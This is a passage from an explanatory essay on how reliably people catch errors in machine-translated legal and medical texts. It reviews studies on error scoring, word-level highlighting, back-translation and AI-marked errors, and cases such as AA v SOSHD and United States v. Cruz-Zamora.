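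Every translator found more errors in ChatGPT's parts than in DeepL's, with totals of 198 and 154. Since the two systems translated different passages, ChatGPT may have had the harder ones. None of the drafts came close to the pass mark of the software the translators used to record errors. But nobody translated the judgment from scratch, so the thesis can't show whether a person would have done better. A stronger model might have avoided some of the errors, particularly the omissions, which Ziobro partly blames on the length of the text.

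Several errors could have changed the legal effect of the judgment:

- In a passage on undisclosed assets and debts, the draft turned the "non-innocent party" into the innocent one. Ziobro credits two of the three translators with noticing. The third edited the same passage to replace passive verbs with active ones.
- Where the judgment says that each spouse enters into it "of his or her own volition", the Polish said "through his or her fault". In Polish law, fault for a divorce can affect who owes maintenance.
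- The draft left out the purpose of registering the judgment, which was to give public notice of property transfers. Only one of the three translators restored it.

Some corrections also introduced errors. One translator turned an order dividing retirement benefits into an order about maintenance. All three translators in one group replaced the draft's version of "waiver of discovery" (giving up the right to obtain evidence from the other side before trial). Ziobro then consulted another sworn translator, who judged that the draft had been right and all three replacements wrong.

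One translator finished checking 1,156 words in ten and a half minutes, or about 14 seconds for every 25 words, which is hardly enough time to read both versions. Ziobro could not tell whether the translators did some of the work outside the software, so the true time may be longer.

### Six minor errors or one reversed obligation

Suppose that one translation of the French lease has six minor errors, such as misplaced commas and clumsy phrases. Another reads perfectly but contains the clause "The Tenant shall repair the roof", although the French gives that duty to the Landlord. Any tenant would prefer the first, but which one scores better depends on how many points each kind of error adds. The table uses the weights from three of the studies, and a higher score is worse.

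| Weights from | Minor error | Most serious error | Six minor errors | One reversed obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziobro | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Rossato | 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Minder and colleagues | 1 | 25 | 6 | 25 |

With Ziobro's weights, the lease that makes the wrong person repair the roof gets the better score. The other two schemes rank the leases correctly, but a heavier penalty only raises the number of minor errors needed to outweigh a serious one. Under Rossato's scheme, a post-editor who removes 14 minor errors but reverses one obligation still improves the score by four points.

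Averaging over many documents can hide the problem further. Suppose a firm translates 100 leases from scratch, with ten minor errors in each and no critical ones. At one point per minor error, the average score is 10. The firm then switches to post-editing, which leaves only four minor errors per lease but reverses an obligation in ten of the leases. With ten points for each reversal, the average becomes

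4 + (10 × 10) / 100 = 5.

The average score has improved by half, but ten clients now have a lease that gives a duty to the wrong party.

Translators can pass a post-editing test and still leave many errors in a legal text. *Post-Editing a Google Translated Output* (Khoury, Alkhawaja and colleagues, 2024) examines a recruitment test in Jordan in which 20 applicants to a translation company corrected Google's English version of a 394-word Arabic lease. Ten were translators with three to five years' experience, and the rest were new graduates. The company's assessors deducted points for errors from a starting score of 100 and passed anyone who kept at least 80. Eight experienced translators and five graduates passed, even though every graduate left at least 14 terminology errors.

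One clause of that lease forbids the tenant from letting or transferring any part of the property without the landlord's written consent, much like the clause in the invented French lease. Khoury and colleagues counted errors only by type, so we can't tell whether anyone who passed had turned this prohibition into a permission. The graduates averaged 22 terminology errors and the experienced translators about ten, but both groups left between two and three mistranslations each. These figures are also doubtful, because the table for the ten experienced translators has eleven rows, and its first ten consistency counts match the graduates' in the same order.

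A safer rule for legal texts would be to count critical errors separately and reject any translation that contains one, however well it scores otherwise. This requires reviewers to agree on which errors are critical, and Ziobro's translators did not agree even on which were major. In one group, one translator marked eight major errors and another marked 29 in the same draft. In the other group, the total error points for a single draft ranged from 29.5 to 91. A law firm would do better to decide before the review which errors make a contract unacceptable, such as a reversed duty or a missing clause, and have the reviewer check for each of them.

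## Error highlighting for professional post-editors

A reviewer who knows which kinds of error to look for still has to find them in forty pages. Word-level quality estimation is meant to help by highlighting the words that are probably wrong. In the lease, it might highlight "may assign", and the reviewer would then check the French clause and notice the *ne*. But reviewers may start to trust whatever has no highlight and read it less carefully.

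Most research on these tools measures how well the highlights match errors that people have marked. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) measured what professional translators did with the highlights. Half of the material came from biomedical abstracts and half from Mastodon and Reddit posts, so none of it was legal text.

### Four versions of the same draft

In the main task, 24 professionals post-edited a machine translation of about 6,800 English words, 12 of them into Italian and 12 into Dutch. Everybody working into the same language had the same draft, but it came in four versions:

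- **No highlights.**
- **Trained model.** The highlights came from XCOMET-XXL, a quality estimation model that had learned from errors people had marked in other translations.
- **Uncertainty.** The highlights came from the translation model itself. The researchers ran it ten times with random parts of the network switched off and marked the words whose probability varied most.
- **Consensus.** Three other professionals per language had already post-edited the draft, and the highlights marked words that at least two of them had changed.

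The researchers first ranked the editors by speed in a practice round. They then gave each version to one fast, one average and one slow editor per language, so six people worked with each version. The editing tool had no spellchecker, glossary or translation memory.

### Thirteen seeded errors

Before producing the highlights, the researchers planted the same 13 critical errors in the draft in both languages. The table shows how many of the six editors corrected each error, calculated from the published percentages.

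| Seeded error | No highlights | Trained model | Uncertainty | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added words | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Title translated literally | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong number | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Verb with the opposite meaning | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong term | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Removed negation | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Name translated literally | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong name | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
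| Swapped numbers | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong acronym | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong acronym in another document | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two more in that document (out of 12) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| **Total (out of 78)** | **34 (44%)** | **47 (60%)** | **47 (60%)** | **49 (63%)** |

The uncertainty method highlighted every seeded error in both languages, but the editors who saw those highlights still left 31 of the 78 uncorrected. The trained model and the consensus each highlighted only a little over 60% of the errors, but editors who saw their highlights corrected about as many.

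The removed negation is the error in the experiment most like the missing *ne*. The English abstract says that "no significant differences were found" between two groups, and the draft said that they were found. Three of the six unaided editors corrected it. The trained model and the uncertainty method both highlighted this error in both languages, yet seven of the 12 editors who saw those highlights left it uncorrected. One possible reason is that software can't highlight a missing word. If it highlights "significant differences" instead, an editor who checks those words against the English will find that they match.

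The trained model's results also hint that editors may trust unmarked text too much. The model highlighted six of the errors in both languages, and the editors using it corrected those 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the unaided editors. But it highlighted none of the added words, and three of the six editors using it missed them, while every unaided editor caught them. With so few people, this could easily be luck. If three of the 12 editors were going to miss the error anyway, all three would end up in the same group 18% of the time.

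### How strong is the result?

If the 78 chances in each condition were independent, a gap as large as the one between 44% and 60% would arise by luck about 4% of the time. However, they come from only six editors, and a careful editor will tend to do well on all 13 errors. If the results of the same editor have a correlation of ρ, the 78 chances are worth only about

78 / (1 + 12ρ)

independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, that comes to 35, and the probability of such a gap arising by luck rises to about 16%. The researchers balanced the groups for speed but planted no errors in the practice round, so we can't tell whether the unaided editors were simply less careful.

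The errors are not independent either. Three of the four wrong acronyms were in the same biomedical document, two of them in the same sentence. Outside that document, the unaided editors corrected 57% of the errors and the aided editors corrected 65% to 70%, so the gain shrinks from 17–19 percentage points to 8–13.

That document also makes it less clear how the highlights helped. The editors with consensus highlights had 12 chances to correct the two acronyms in one sentence, and they made seven corrections. But the consensus highlights covered only one of the two acronyms, and only in Dutch, so at least four of the seven corrections were to words with no highlight. Perhaps a highlight elsewhere in the document made those editors suspicious of all its acronyms, or perhaps they were better at checking acronyms anyway.

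The experiment is therefore decent evidence that highlights help somewhat with critical errors, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### Errors that everyone missed

The six unaided editors tended to miss the same errors. None of them corrected any of the three acronyms in that document. If every editor had a 44% chance of correcting each error, the chance that all six would miss a given error would be about 3%, and the chance that all six would miss the same three or more of the 13 errors would be less than 1%.

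These figures also allow a rough estimate of what a second unaided editor would add, if we ignore the difference between the two languages. Two editors picked at random from the six would together correct about 61% of the errors, compared with 68% if their misses were independent. All six together corrected ten of the 13 errors, or 77%, and none of them corrected the other three.

On this estimate, a second editor raises the correction rate by about as much as the highlights did, but costs far more. The two could work well together if the software finds what people overlook. The uncertainty method highlighted all three acronyms that the unaided editors missed.

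Highlights based on human consensus are less likely to do this, because they can only mark what people noticed. They covered 11 of the seeded errors in Dutch but only five in Italian. If the translators whose edits formed the consensus saw the seeded errors, as the order of the work suggests, at least two of the three Italian translators left the relevant words unchanged in each of the other eight. Sarti and colleagues treat consensus as the best case for highlighting. It does predict most ordinary edits best, but it may be the worst choice for errors that nearly everyone misses.

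### Finding errors or prompting edits

An editor may change a highlighted word because it is wrong, or only because somebody highlighted it. To separate the two, the researchers took the highlights from each version and laid them over the edits of the people who had never seen them. If the unaided editors had changed the same words, the highlights were pointing at something that editors wanted to change anyway. The measure is

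Λ = share of highlighted text that editors changed / share of other text that they changed.

A value of 1 would mean that the highlights had no connection with the edits.

| Highlights | Italian, highlights shown | Italian, unaided edits | Dutch, highlights shown | Dutch, unaided edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 4.62 | 6.00 | 4.33 | 2.55 |
| Uncertainty | 2.27 | 2.75 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
| Trained model | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.43 | 2.33 |
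| Random words | – | 1.20 | – | 1.14 |

All three kinds of highlight did better than random ones, so they mark real problems more often than chance would. But in Dutch, the ratios were clearly higher when editors could see the highlights, so some of the edits were probably responses to the highlights themselves.

The Italian editors, by contrast, changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. Many of the extra edits fell outside the highlights. Editors who saw the trained model's highlights changed about 14% of the unhighlighted text, while the unaided editors changed about 4% of the same text. The highlights may have made editors distrust the whole draft. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences between Italian and Dutch translators may play a part, but with three unaided editors per language, personal habits could explain much of the difference.

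This test counts a highlight as useful only if unaided editors changed the same words, so it leaves out the cases that matter most, the errors those editors missed. For example, the uncertainty method got no credit for highlighting the three acronyms that all of them missed.

### Other errors in the final texts

The seeded errors were only a small part of the draft's errors. Six more translators per language marked the errors in a sample of the draft and in every edited version of it. The table gives the major errors, averaged over the three editors in each group.

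| | Raw draft | No highlights | Trained model | Uncertainty | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 55 | 19 | 28 | 42 | 6 |
| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 30 | 18 | 32 |

In four of the six comparisons, editors with highlights left more major errors than editors without them. Editors with uncertainty highlights had the best result in Dutch and by far the worst in Italian, where their edited texts contained 24 major mistranslations on average, compared with 21 in the raw draft. Either the editors introduced errors or the people marking the errors were inconsistent. A single weak editor could also have raised the average error count for a group of three. Still, these results make it hard to claim that highlighting improved the translations overall.

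Highlighting also didn't reliably save time. Two-thirds of the editors were slower on the biomedical texts with highlights than they were on a later task without them, and some took up to twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights. Sarti and colleagues think this is because editors stop to check highlighted medical terms but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a Reddit comment.

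### Why most editors saw no benefit

In a questionnaire afterwards, most editors said the highlights had not influenced their choices or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Only one of the six editors who saw consensus highlights said they made the work faster and easier.

The editors had good reason to be annoyed, since they left between 63% (consensus highlights in Italian) and 80% (uncertainty highlights in Dutch) of the highlighted text unchanged. These figures overstate the number of false alarms because they count characters, and a highlight covers a whole word even if only its ending is wrong. Even so, an editor who has checked ten highlights and found two errors will probably check the next one less carefully.

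Any benefit would also have been hard to notice. A gain of 17 percentage points on 13 errors is about two extra corrections per editor in 6,800 words. An editor who corrects a highlighted error can't know whether they would have found it without help, and nobody told the editors what they had missed. Their opinions are therefore poor evidence that the highlights had no effect, although they are good evidence that the highlights were tiresome.

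### How accurate the highlights need to be

Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, tried to find the accuracy at which highlighting starts to help. They used F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of highlighted words that are wrong) and recall *R* (the share of wrong words that are highlighted):

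F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Seventeen people corrected German translations of 32 Wikipedia sentences, with highlights from a real model that scored 63.5% and from simulated ones that scored 75%, 85% and 95%. The researchers created the simulated highlights by adding mistakes to the correct answers. They concluded that existing models were not good enough and that highlighting needs an F1 of at least 80%. They judged the final translations partly by how much editing it would take to turn them into a reference version, which counts a missing "not" the same as any other missing word.

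An F1 of 80% may be impossible to reach, because editors don't agree on what needs changing. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025), by most of the same team, used the data from their highlighting experiment to compare each editor's changes with those of the others. The average F1 was 41%. The best version of the trained model reached 37%, so it predicted an editor's changes nearly as well as a colleague would. Many of those changes are matters of taste. A law firm could reasonably ask for software that marks only critical errors, on which editors might agree more.

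The default settings of such software may also suit researchers better than reviewers. On another set of texts, translated from English into Italian, the trained model's highlights had a precision of 51% to 60% but covered only 26% to 32% of the words a professional had changed. Sarti and colleagues warn that editors who assume the highlights are complete could overlook the remaining errors. Lowering the threshold for highlighting would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

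### Checking errors that an AI has marked

Reviewers can also start from errors that a language model has marked. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had GPT-4 mark possible errors in translations from English into German. Professional translators then removed, changed or added marks and gave each translation a score. Other annotators did the same work without the AI's marks.

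To see who was paying attention, the researchers garbled part of some translations and made sure that the AI's marks did not cover the garbled words. In their example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ends in "squirrels are never". Annotators with the AI's help marked 71% of these phrases, and those without it marked 56%. If people relied on the AI to find everything, the annotators with its help should have missed more of the phrases than the others did.

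The scores suggest the opposite, though. The unaided annotators scored the garbled version lower than the original in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for the assisted ones. Some of the unaided annotators apparently noticed the nonsense and lowered the score without marking it. Together, the two measures don't clearly show whether the AI's marks made people more or less attentive. Nonsense is also much easier to spot than a legal error such as "may" in place of "shall".

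The annotators accepted fewer of the AI's marks after it failed, going from 84% in the document just before a garbled one to 73% in the document just after. Noticing an obvious software mistake may make reviewers more careful for a while, which is one argument for planting a few errors in routine work.

The annotators marked no errors in 88% of the sentences where GPT-4 had marked none. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 finds most errors, but annotators who assumed that unmarked sentences were correct would have produced the same figure.

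False marks are also a risk, because a reviewer may "correct" a term that was right. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Google researchers gave professional translators sets of marked errors to check. Some sets included false marks on words that no earlier annotator had faulted. The translators kept 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English texts and 25% in English-to-German ones. One translator kept 79%. An office that gives its reviewers an AI error detector should probably find out which reviewers accept nearly all of its marks.

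The same experiment measured the value of a second look at news translations. The additions are a percentage of the errors already marked.

| Marks being checked | New errors added, Chinese to English | New errors added, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| The translator's own | 30% | 41% |
| Another translator's | 59% | 55% |
| An automatic system's | 174% | 202% |

The translators added more to other people's marks than to their own. Some of the additions may reflect differences of opinion, since the translators also deleted about a tenth of their own marks and between a fifth and a quarter of other people's. The automatic systems marked far fewer errors than people did, so the translators had more to add. Translators who started with the systems' marks still came slightly closer to the double-checked results than those who started with no marks, and took 2% to 12% less time.

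Both experiments asked people to mark errors, not to fix them, so they don't show how good the final text would have been.

### Grades, explanations and automatic repairs

Some tools grade whole sentences instead of highlighting words. Liu, Dai and Li (2025), in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow*, had 31 translation students in China post-edit English news without grades. A week later, the students post-edited different texts with each sentence graded A, B or C. With the grades, they needed 0.95 seconds per word instead of 1.27. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the graded task always came second.

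The study did not count the errors that the students left in the text, so they may have saved time by working more efficiently or by checking less. Software could easily give an A to the fluent "may assign" sentence in the lease, and a reviewer who spends less time on A sentences would then spend less time on that sentence.

Explanations might help more than bare highlights. If the software displayed a note that the French *ne* has no equivalent in the English, the reviewer could confirm the error in seconds. The volunteers who tried *TranslationCorrect* could hover over a highlight to read GPT-4o's explanation. They rated this version slightly less mentally demanding than plain highlights from a trained model, but said it took slightly more effort. Each person saw only two sentences per version, and nobody measured how many errors they caught. A convincing explanation of a nonexistent error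 could also do more harm than a false highlight.

Language models can also repair errors before a person sees the text. In *Diagnose, Then Repair*, Wang and Wu (2026) had one model list the errors in translations of online shopping texts and another fix only those. An automatic quality score rose in all six languages tested. But when seven models checked the repaired German texts, they flagged between 5% and 32% of segments as still needing work, depending on the model, and a second round of repairs lowered the score with five of the seven.

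Wang and Wu did not test what a human reviewer would do with the repaired text. That text would probably contain fewer errors, but the reviewer might also catch a smaller share of them. Showing the reviewer each repair next to the original wording might help by making wrong repairs easy to find.

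## Reviewers who cannot read the original

Highlights and suggested repairs are most useful to someone who can check them against the source text. A judge who reads no French can't do that with a French lease, and neither can most lawyers who receive foreign documents. The French landlord and an asylum seeker whose Arabic statement is machine-translated into English have the reverse problem. They know what the original says but can't read the translation.

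### Reading only the translation

The GREVIS study by Brunette, Gagnon and Hine suggests what professionals lose without the source text. Fourteen translators revised human translations in a variety of genres, first comparing them with the source. A few days later they revised the same translations reading only the target text. Mossop reports that those working from English into French failed to make 890 needed corrections without the source and 727 with it. Adding the errors the revisers introduced (89 and 113) gives 979 residual errors without the source and 840 with it, which is 14% fewer.

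The revisers had seen the source a few days before they worked without it, so people new to the texts might have missed even more. They also knew the source language. A judge who knows no French would have no reason to question "the actual rent" in an English lease, but a translator may suspect that the French had *actuel*, which means "current".

The revisers corrected few errors with or without the source. Without it, they made 81 of the 971 corrections needed (8%). They made 25% when they had the source, assuming the texts needed the same 971 corrections. The study also assessed readability and suitability for the intended readers, so many of the missed corrections may have had little to do with meaning.

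Hans Krings found a much higher correction rate among students of technical translation who post-edited machine output without the source. According to Mossop, the students corrected almost 80% of the errors, and the average rating of the German sentences rose from 2.39 to 3.38 out of 5. Krings first published this work as a dissertation in 1994, when machine translations contained many gross errors that anyone could spot. The errors the students left would typically mislead a reader seriously.

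Many of these errors arose because the software mistook one part of speech for another. For example, a system might read "check valves", a type of valve, as an instruction to inspect valves. The students corrected only about half of such errors. They guessed the meaning from context and general knowledge, and often produced a sentence that had little to do with the original.

Koponen and Salmi (2015), in *On the correctness of machine translation*, judged whole sentences instead of counting errors. They had 48 students edit Finnish machine translations of two English news articles without seeing the English. The students corrected the meaning of 303 (40%) of the 763 edited sentences that were wrong before editing, but introduced a wrong meaning into 60 of the 273 that were right. After editing, about half of the sentences had the right meaning. Wrong word endings were fairly easy to repair,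 while mistranslated idioms and missing content caused the most difficulty.

These students at least had plenty of warning. Of the 120 sentences in the raw drafts, 90 had the wrong meaning, and 87 of those also contained language errors. The students marked sentences as unintelligible 331 times, and they were nearly always right to be suspicious. A judge who received such a text could send it back and ask for a better one. Today's software produces far fewer broken sentences, so a reader without the source gets much less warning. A judge would have no reason to query a fluent sentence such as "The Tenant may assign the lease", even if it was mistranslated.

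### How back-translation exposes and hides errors

The French landlord can check the English lease by back-translation, using software to translate it back into French. "The Tenant may assign the lease without the Landlord's written consent" should become something like *Le Preneur peut céder le bail sans l'accord écrit du Bailleur*. The *ne* in the original French is missing, so the landlord can see that the English lease wrongly allows the tenant to assign the lease without consent.

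Back-translation fails to reveal an error when translating back reverses it. In Prieto Ramos and Guzmán's revision study, the Spanish text used *magistrado*, which means a senior judge in Spain, for "magistrate". An English lawyer who has *magistrado* translated back will probably get "magistrate", because the two words look alike and many existing translations pair them. The lawyer sees the original word again and concludes that the Spanish is right. Using a different system to translate back may not help, since both have probably learned from texts that make the same mistake. People who use one AI system to check another would have this problem whenever the two share a misconception.

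Translating back into English can also introduce errors. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) gives a hospital example in which a sentence beginning "You were in the hospital" came back from Chinese as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs don't mark tense as English verbs do, so the change from "were" to "are" doesn't mean the Chinese was wrong.

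Suppose that five of a lease's 100 clauses contain a serious error, and that back-translation exposes three of them and hides two. A careful landlord who catches all three still accepts 97 clauses, two of which are wrong. The chance that an accepted clause is wrong has fallen from one in 20 to about one in 50. That justifies somewhat more confidence in those clauses, but not enough to stop worrying about them.

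### Deciding whether to share a translation

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other kinds of feedback. They analysed the decisions of 72 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and imagined having a neighbour who read only Spanish. For each translation, they decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They then decided again with one kind of feedback:

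- **Error highlights**, from the same trained model that Sarti and colleagues used, marked suspect words in the Spanish.
- **An explanation**, written by a language model, assessed the translation in a few sentences.
- **A back-translation** came from Google Translate.
- **A question-and-answer table** contained questions about the English sentence, written by a language model. The model answered each question twice, once from the English and once from the back-translation, and a change of colour showed where the answers differed.

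Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Feedback | All 20, before feedback | All 20, with feedback | Safe ones, with feedback | Unsafe ones, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59% | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| Explanation | 63% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 60% | 72% | 81% | 62% |
| Question-and-answer table | 66% | 77% | 85% | 69% |

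All the improvements except the one from highlights were statistically significant. Before feedback, participants stopped 51% of the unsafe translations. Even with the best feedback, they would have sent the neighbour almost a third of them.

An obvious problem with the highlights was that they marked Spanish words for people who didn't know Spanish. One participant called them useless because they didn't show what the marked words meant. The highlights might work better for a judge, who could at least read the marked words.

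Explanations helped people stop unsafe translations about as well as question-and-answer tables did, but also led them to hold back 29% of the safe ones, compared with 15% for the tables. People changed a correct decision to an incorrect one in 13% of cases after reading an explanation, compared with 7% to 8% after seeing a back-translation or a question-and-answer table. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, since they rated all three equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. Someone who doesn't know Spanish can't check the verdict in an explanation, but a back-translation gives them two English sentences to compare.

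However, the experiment may make back-translation look better than it is. Ki and colleagues created the errors by altering good Spanish translations, for example by changing or omitting information. Google Translate had not made these errors, so it was not especially likely to undo them when translating the text back. It might undo more of its own errors, and the question-and-answer tables would then miss them too, because they depend on the back-translation.

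Half of the translations in the experiment were unsafe, far more than a good system would normally produce. If only five in 100 sentences were unsafe and people performed as they did with the question-and-answer table, they would stop three or four of the five, along with about 14 safe ones. A bilingual reviewer could then check about 18 sentences instead of 100, but one or two unsafe sentences would reach the neighbour. More could get through, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

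The participants could read the source text, so their results don't apply to a judge who can't. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation would not suit people who can read only the translation. If the judge had the English lease translated back into French, they would have two French texts that they couldn't read. They would do better to get a second English translation from the French and compare the two. One would say "may" and the other "may not", unless both had dropped the *ne*.

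### Physicians and discharge instructions

The best evidence on serious errors comes from medicine. Mehandru and colleagues showed 65 physicians 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, which Google had translated into Chinese. None of the physicians knew Chinese. They decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without help and then with an aid. For 35 physicians, the aid was a back-translation. The other 30 saw one of three quality estimation labels for each translation: consistent with the source, keeps most of the meaning, or misses significant parts.

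Three bilingual physicians had already judged the accuracy of each translation and how much harm it could do. The table gives the published examples.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk to the patient | Right decision, back-translation | Right decision, label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for epilepsy | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
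| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| A painkiller that causes drowsiness | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation did better on every sentence in the table, but it was far from reliable. More than two-thirds of the physicians who saw a back-translation made the wrong decision about the painkillers to avoid, perhaps because the back-translated English looked much like the original.

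The labels did worse on dangerous errors because they were often too favorable. Nine of the 28 translations carried a moderate or greater risk of harm. The software rated two of these as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the meaning. A physician who followed the labels would have had little reason to withhold those seven translations.

Yet the physicians with labels did better overall. Mehandru and colleagues scored correct decisions positively and wrong ones negatively, in proportion to the physician's confidence. Labels raised this score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9. The physicians with back-translations did better on bad translations but worse on good ones, probably because a clumsy back-translation gave them reasons to reject adequate Chinese.

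Which aid is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found a risk of significant harm in 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese and 2% of those it translated into Spanish. If a hospital withholds many harmless sentences to stop those few, some patients get no written instructions in their own language unless somebody translates them properly. False alarms do less damage in a lease or a court order, where a bilingual person can review the doubtful clauses before anyone signs, so back-translation would be the safer choice there.

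The physicians themselves had more confidence in the labels. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their confidence in using quality estimation at work at 2.6. Those who had seen back-translations gave Google Translate 1.6. They may have trusted it less because they had seen how it changed their sentences.

### More confidence but no better translations

In everyday messages, back-translation can have the opposite effect. Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to write the kind of messages people type into web forms, such as a special request to a hotel. Software translated the messages into Czech or Estonian, and participants could reword their English until they were happy with the result. Depending on the message, they saw a back-translation, highlights on doubtful words, suggested paraphrases,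 some combination of these, or no help.

Back-translation raised people's confidence in the translation by 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but ratings by Czech and Estonian speakers showed no significant improvement in quality. Across all the messages, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14, so confidence was a poor indicator of quality. However, the average quality was already 4.2 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

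Zouhar and colleagues also compared earlier versions of the messages with the final ones. When people had only the back-translation to help them, the final translation matched their English better by a third of a point, but their English had moved about a quarter of a point away from the message they were supposed to send. Overall, the translation was not significantly closer to the intended message. People seem to have reworded their messages into something the software could translate.

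Some of the changes helped. One participant wrote "I teach my son English", and the software translated "English" as the Czech word for an Englishman. Changing "English" to "English language" fixed the problem. Another participant, writing about an identity document, replaced "has expired" with "out of date", and the Czech then described the document as obsolete.

A slight change in meaning matters more in a lease than in a hotel guest's request. If the back-translation of "shall not assign" reads oddly and the landlord rewords the original to "should not assign", the new back-translation may look perfect even though the clause now only advises against assignment instead of prohibiting it.

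None of these three experiments used legal texts. The participants could all read the source, and they judged one sentence or short message at a time. A landlord checking a forty-page lease would have far more text to compare and would probably compare it less carefully.

### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

In October 2026, a judge in a British immigration tribunal considered a letter that ChatGPT had translated from Arabic. In the case, *AA v SOSHD*, a man known as AA was appealing against the Home Office's refusal to give him protection in the UK. A witness, YR, wrote that he had been politically active with AA in Egypt. The letter certified that AA was a member of the Muslim Brotherhood and called him one of its "distinguished" members.

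The barrister Lee (2026) quotes the judge's account in *AA v SOSHD*, a commentary named after the case. YR first told the tribunal that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it. The judge then noticed a sentence at the end of the letter, apparently left over from a chatbot's reply, offering to adapt it to "a formal affidavit format" or to use "more neutral wording". Asked about this, YR said that he had written the letter himself in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it, and that his daughter had compared the two versions to make sure they meant the same.

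The judge could therefore check a good deal without relying on the Arabic. The English contained an obvious sign of AI use, and the witness was there to answer questions. The judge could also compare the letter with AA's own evidence. But these checks could not establish whether "distinguished" was a fair translation of the Arabic word, and the tribunal depended on the daughter for that.

The stray sentence is some evidence of how well she checked. It was rather like a seeded error, because nothing in the Arabic matched it and a full comparison should have exposed it. She may have checked only the passages her father wrote, or someone may have copied the text from ChatGPT again after she finished. AA's solicitors then filed the letter without noticing the sentence, although they needed no Arabic to see that it didn't belong. The judge called it "unfortunate" that the tribunal had to notice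 it instead.

The judge also regretted that YR had not provided a witness statement with a statement of truth, the witness's formal confirmation that the contents are true. The judge recorded that Mr Lack, who argued against the letter, did not ask the tribunal to give it less weight because ChatGPT was used to translate it, given that there had been "some human involvement". The case therefore leaves open how much weight a tribunal should give a machine translation when the other side challenges it.

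Mr Lack objected that YR's evidence went further than AA's own account of his political involvement. A translation error could produce such a discrepancy. If YR had called AA "well known" in Arabic and the software had translated this as "distinguished", a truthful witness would seem to be exaggerating. Nothing in the passages Lee quotes suggests this happened, but if it had, the judge would have needed an interpreter or an independent translation to find out.

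A trace of ChatGPT in a letter is also ambiguous, because it could mean that an honest witness needed a translation or that somebody invented the letter. The Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal that decided AA's case, has seen plenty of invented evidence, including false bank statements and birth certificates. Rose (2026) reports in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* that the Upper Tribunal said suspected AI use "is not by itself an indication of fraud" but called for particular vigilance. Asking for the original letter would help tell the two explanations apart, though somebody could forge that too.

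Lawyers who want to check a translation can't simply paste it into a chatbot. According to EIN, an information service on UK immigration law, the Upper Tribunal has warned that uploading client material to tools such as ChatGPT puts it in the public domain. This would breach the client's confidentiality and could end the legal privilege that protects the material from disclosure. A solicitor who can't read Arabic would therefore need a secure translation tool or the help of someone who can read it.

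### A car search and an arrest

Police have also acted on translations that they couldn't check. In 2017, a Kansas state trooper who spoke little Spanish used Google Translate to ask a driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, for permission to search his car. The trooper found drugs, and Cruz-Zamora asked the court to exclude them as evidence. The software had translated the request as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which can mean "Can I look for the car?" (A clearer verb for searching a car is *registrar*.)

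In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the federal court in Kansas excluded the drugs because the government had not proved that the driver understood the request and freely agreed to it. The court also held that the trooper could not reasonably rely on Google Translate to get consent for a warrantless search. Back-translation might not have helped, because *buscar* can also be translated back as "search". Unlike the trooper, the court could hear from professional interpreters.

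Also in 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a photograph he had posted on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer. Its Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". The police held him for several hours. According to the newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, although one could have done so in a few seconds.

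## Courts and laws that rely on a human check

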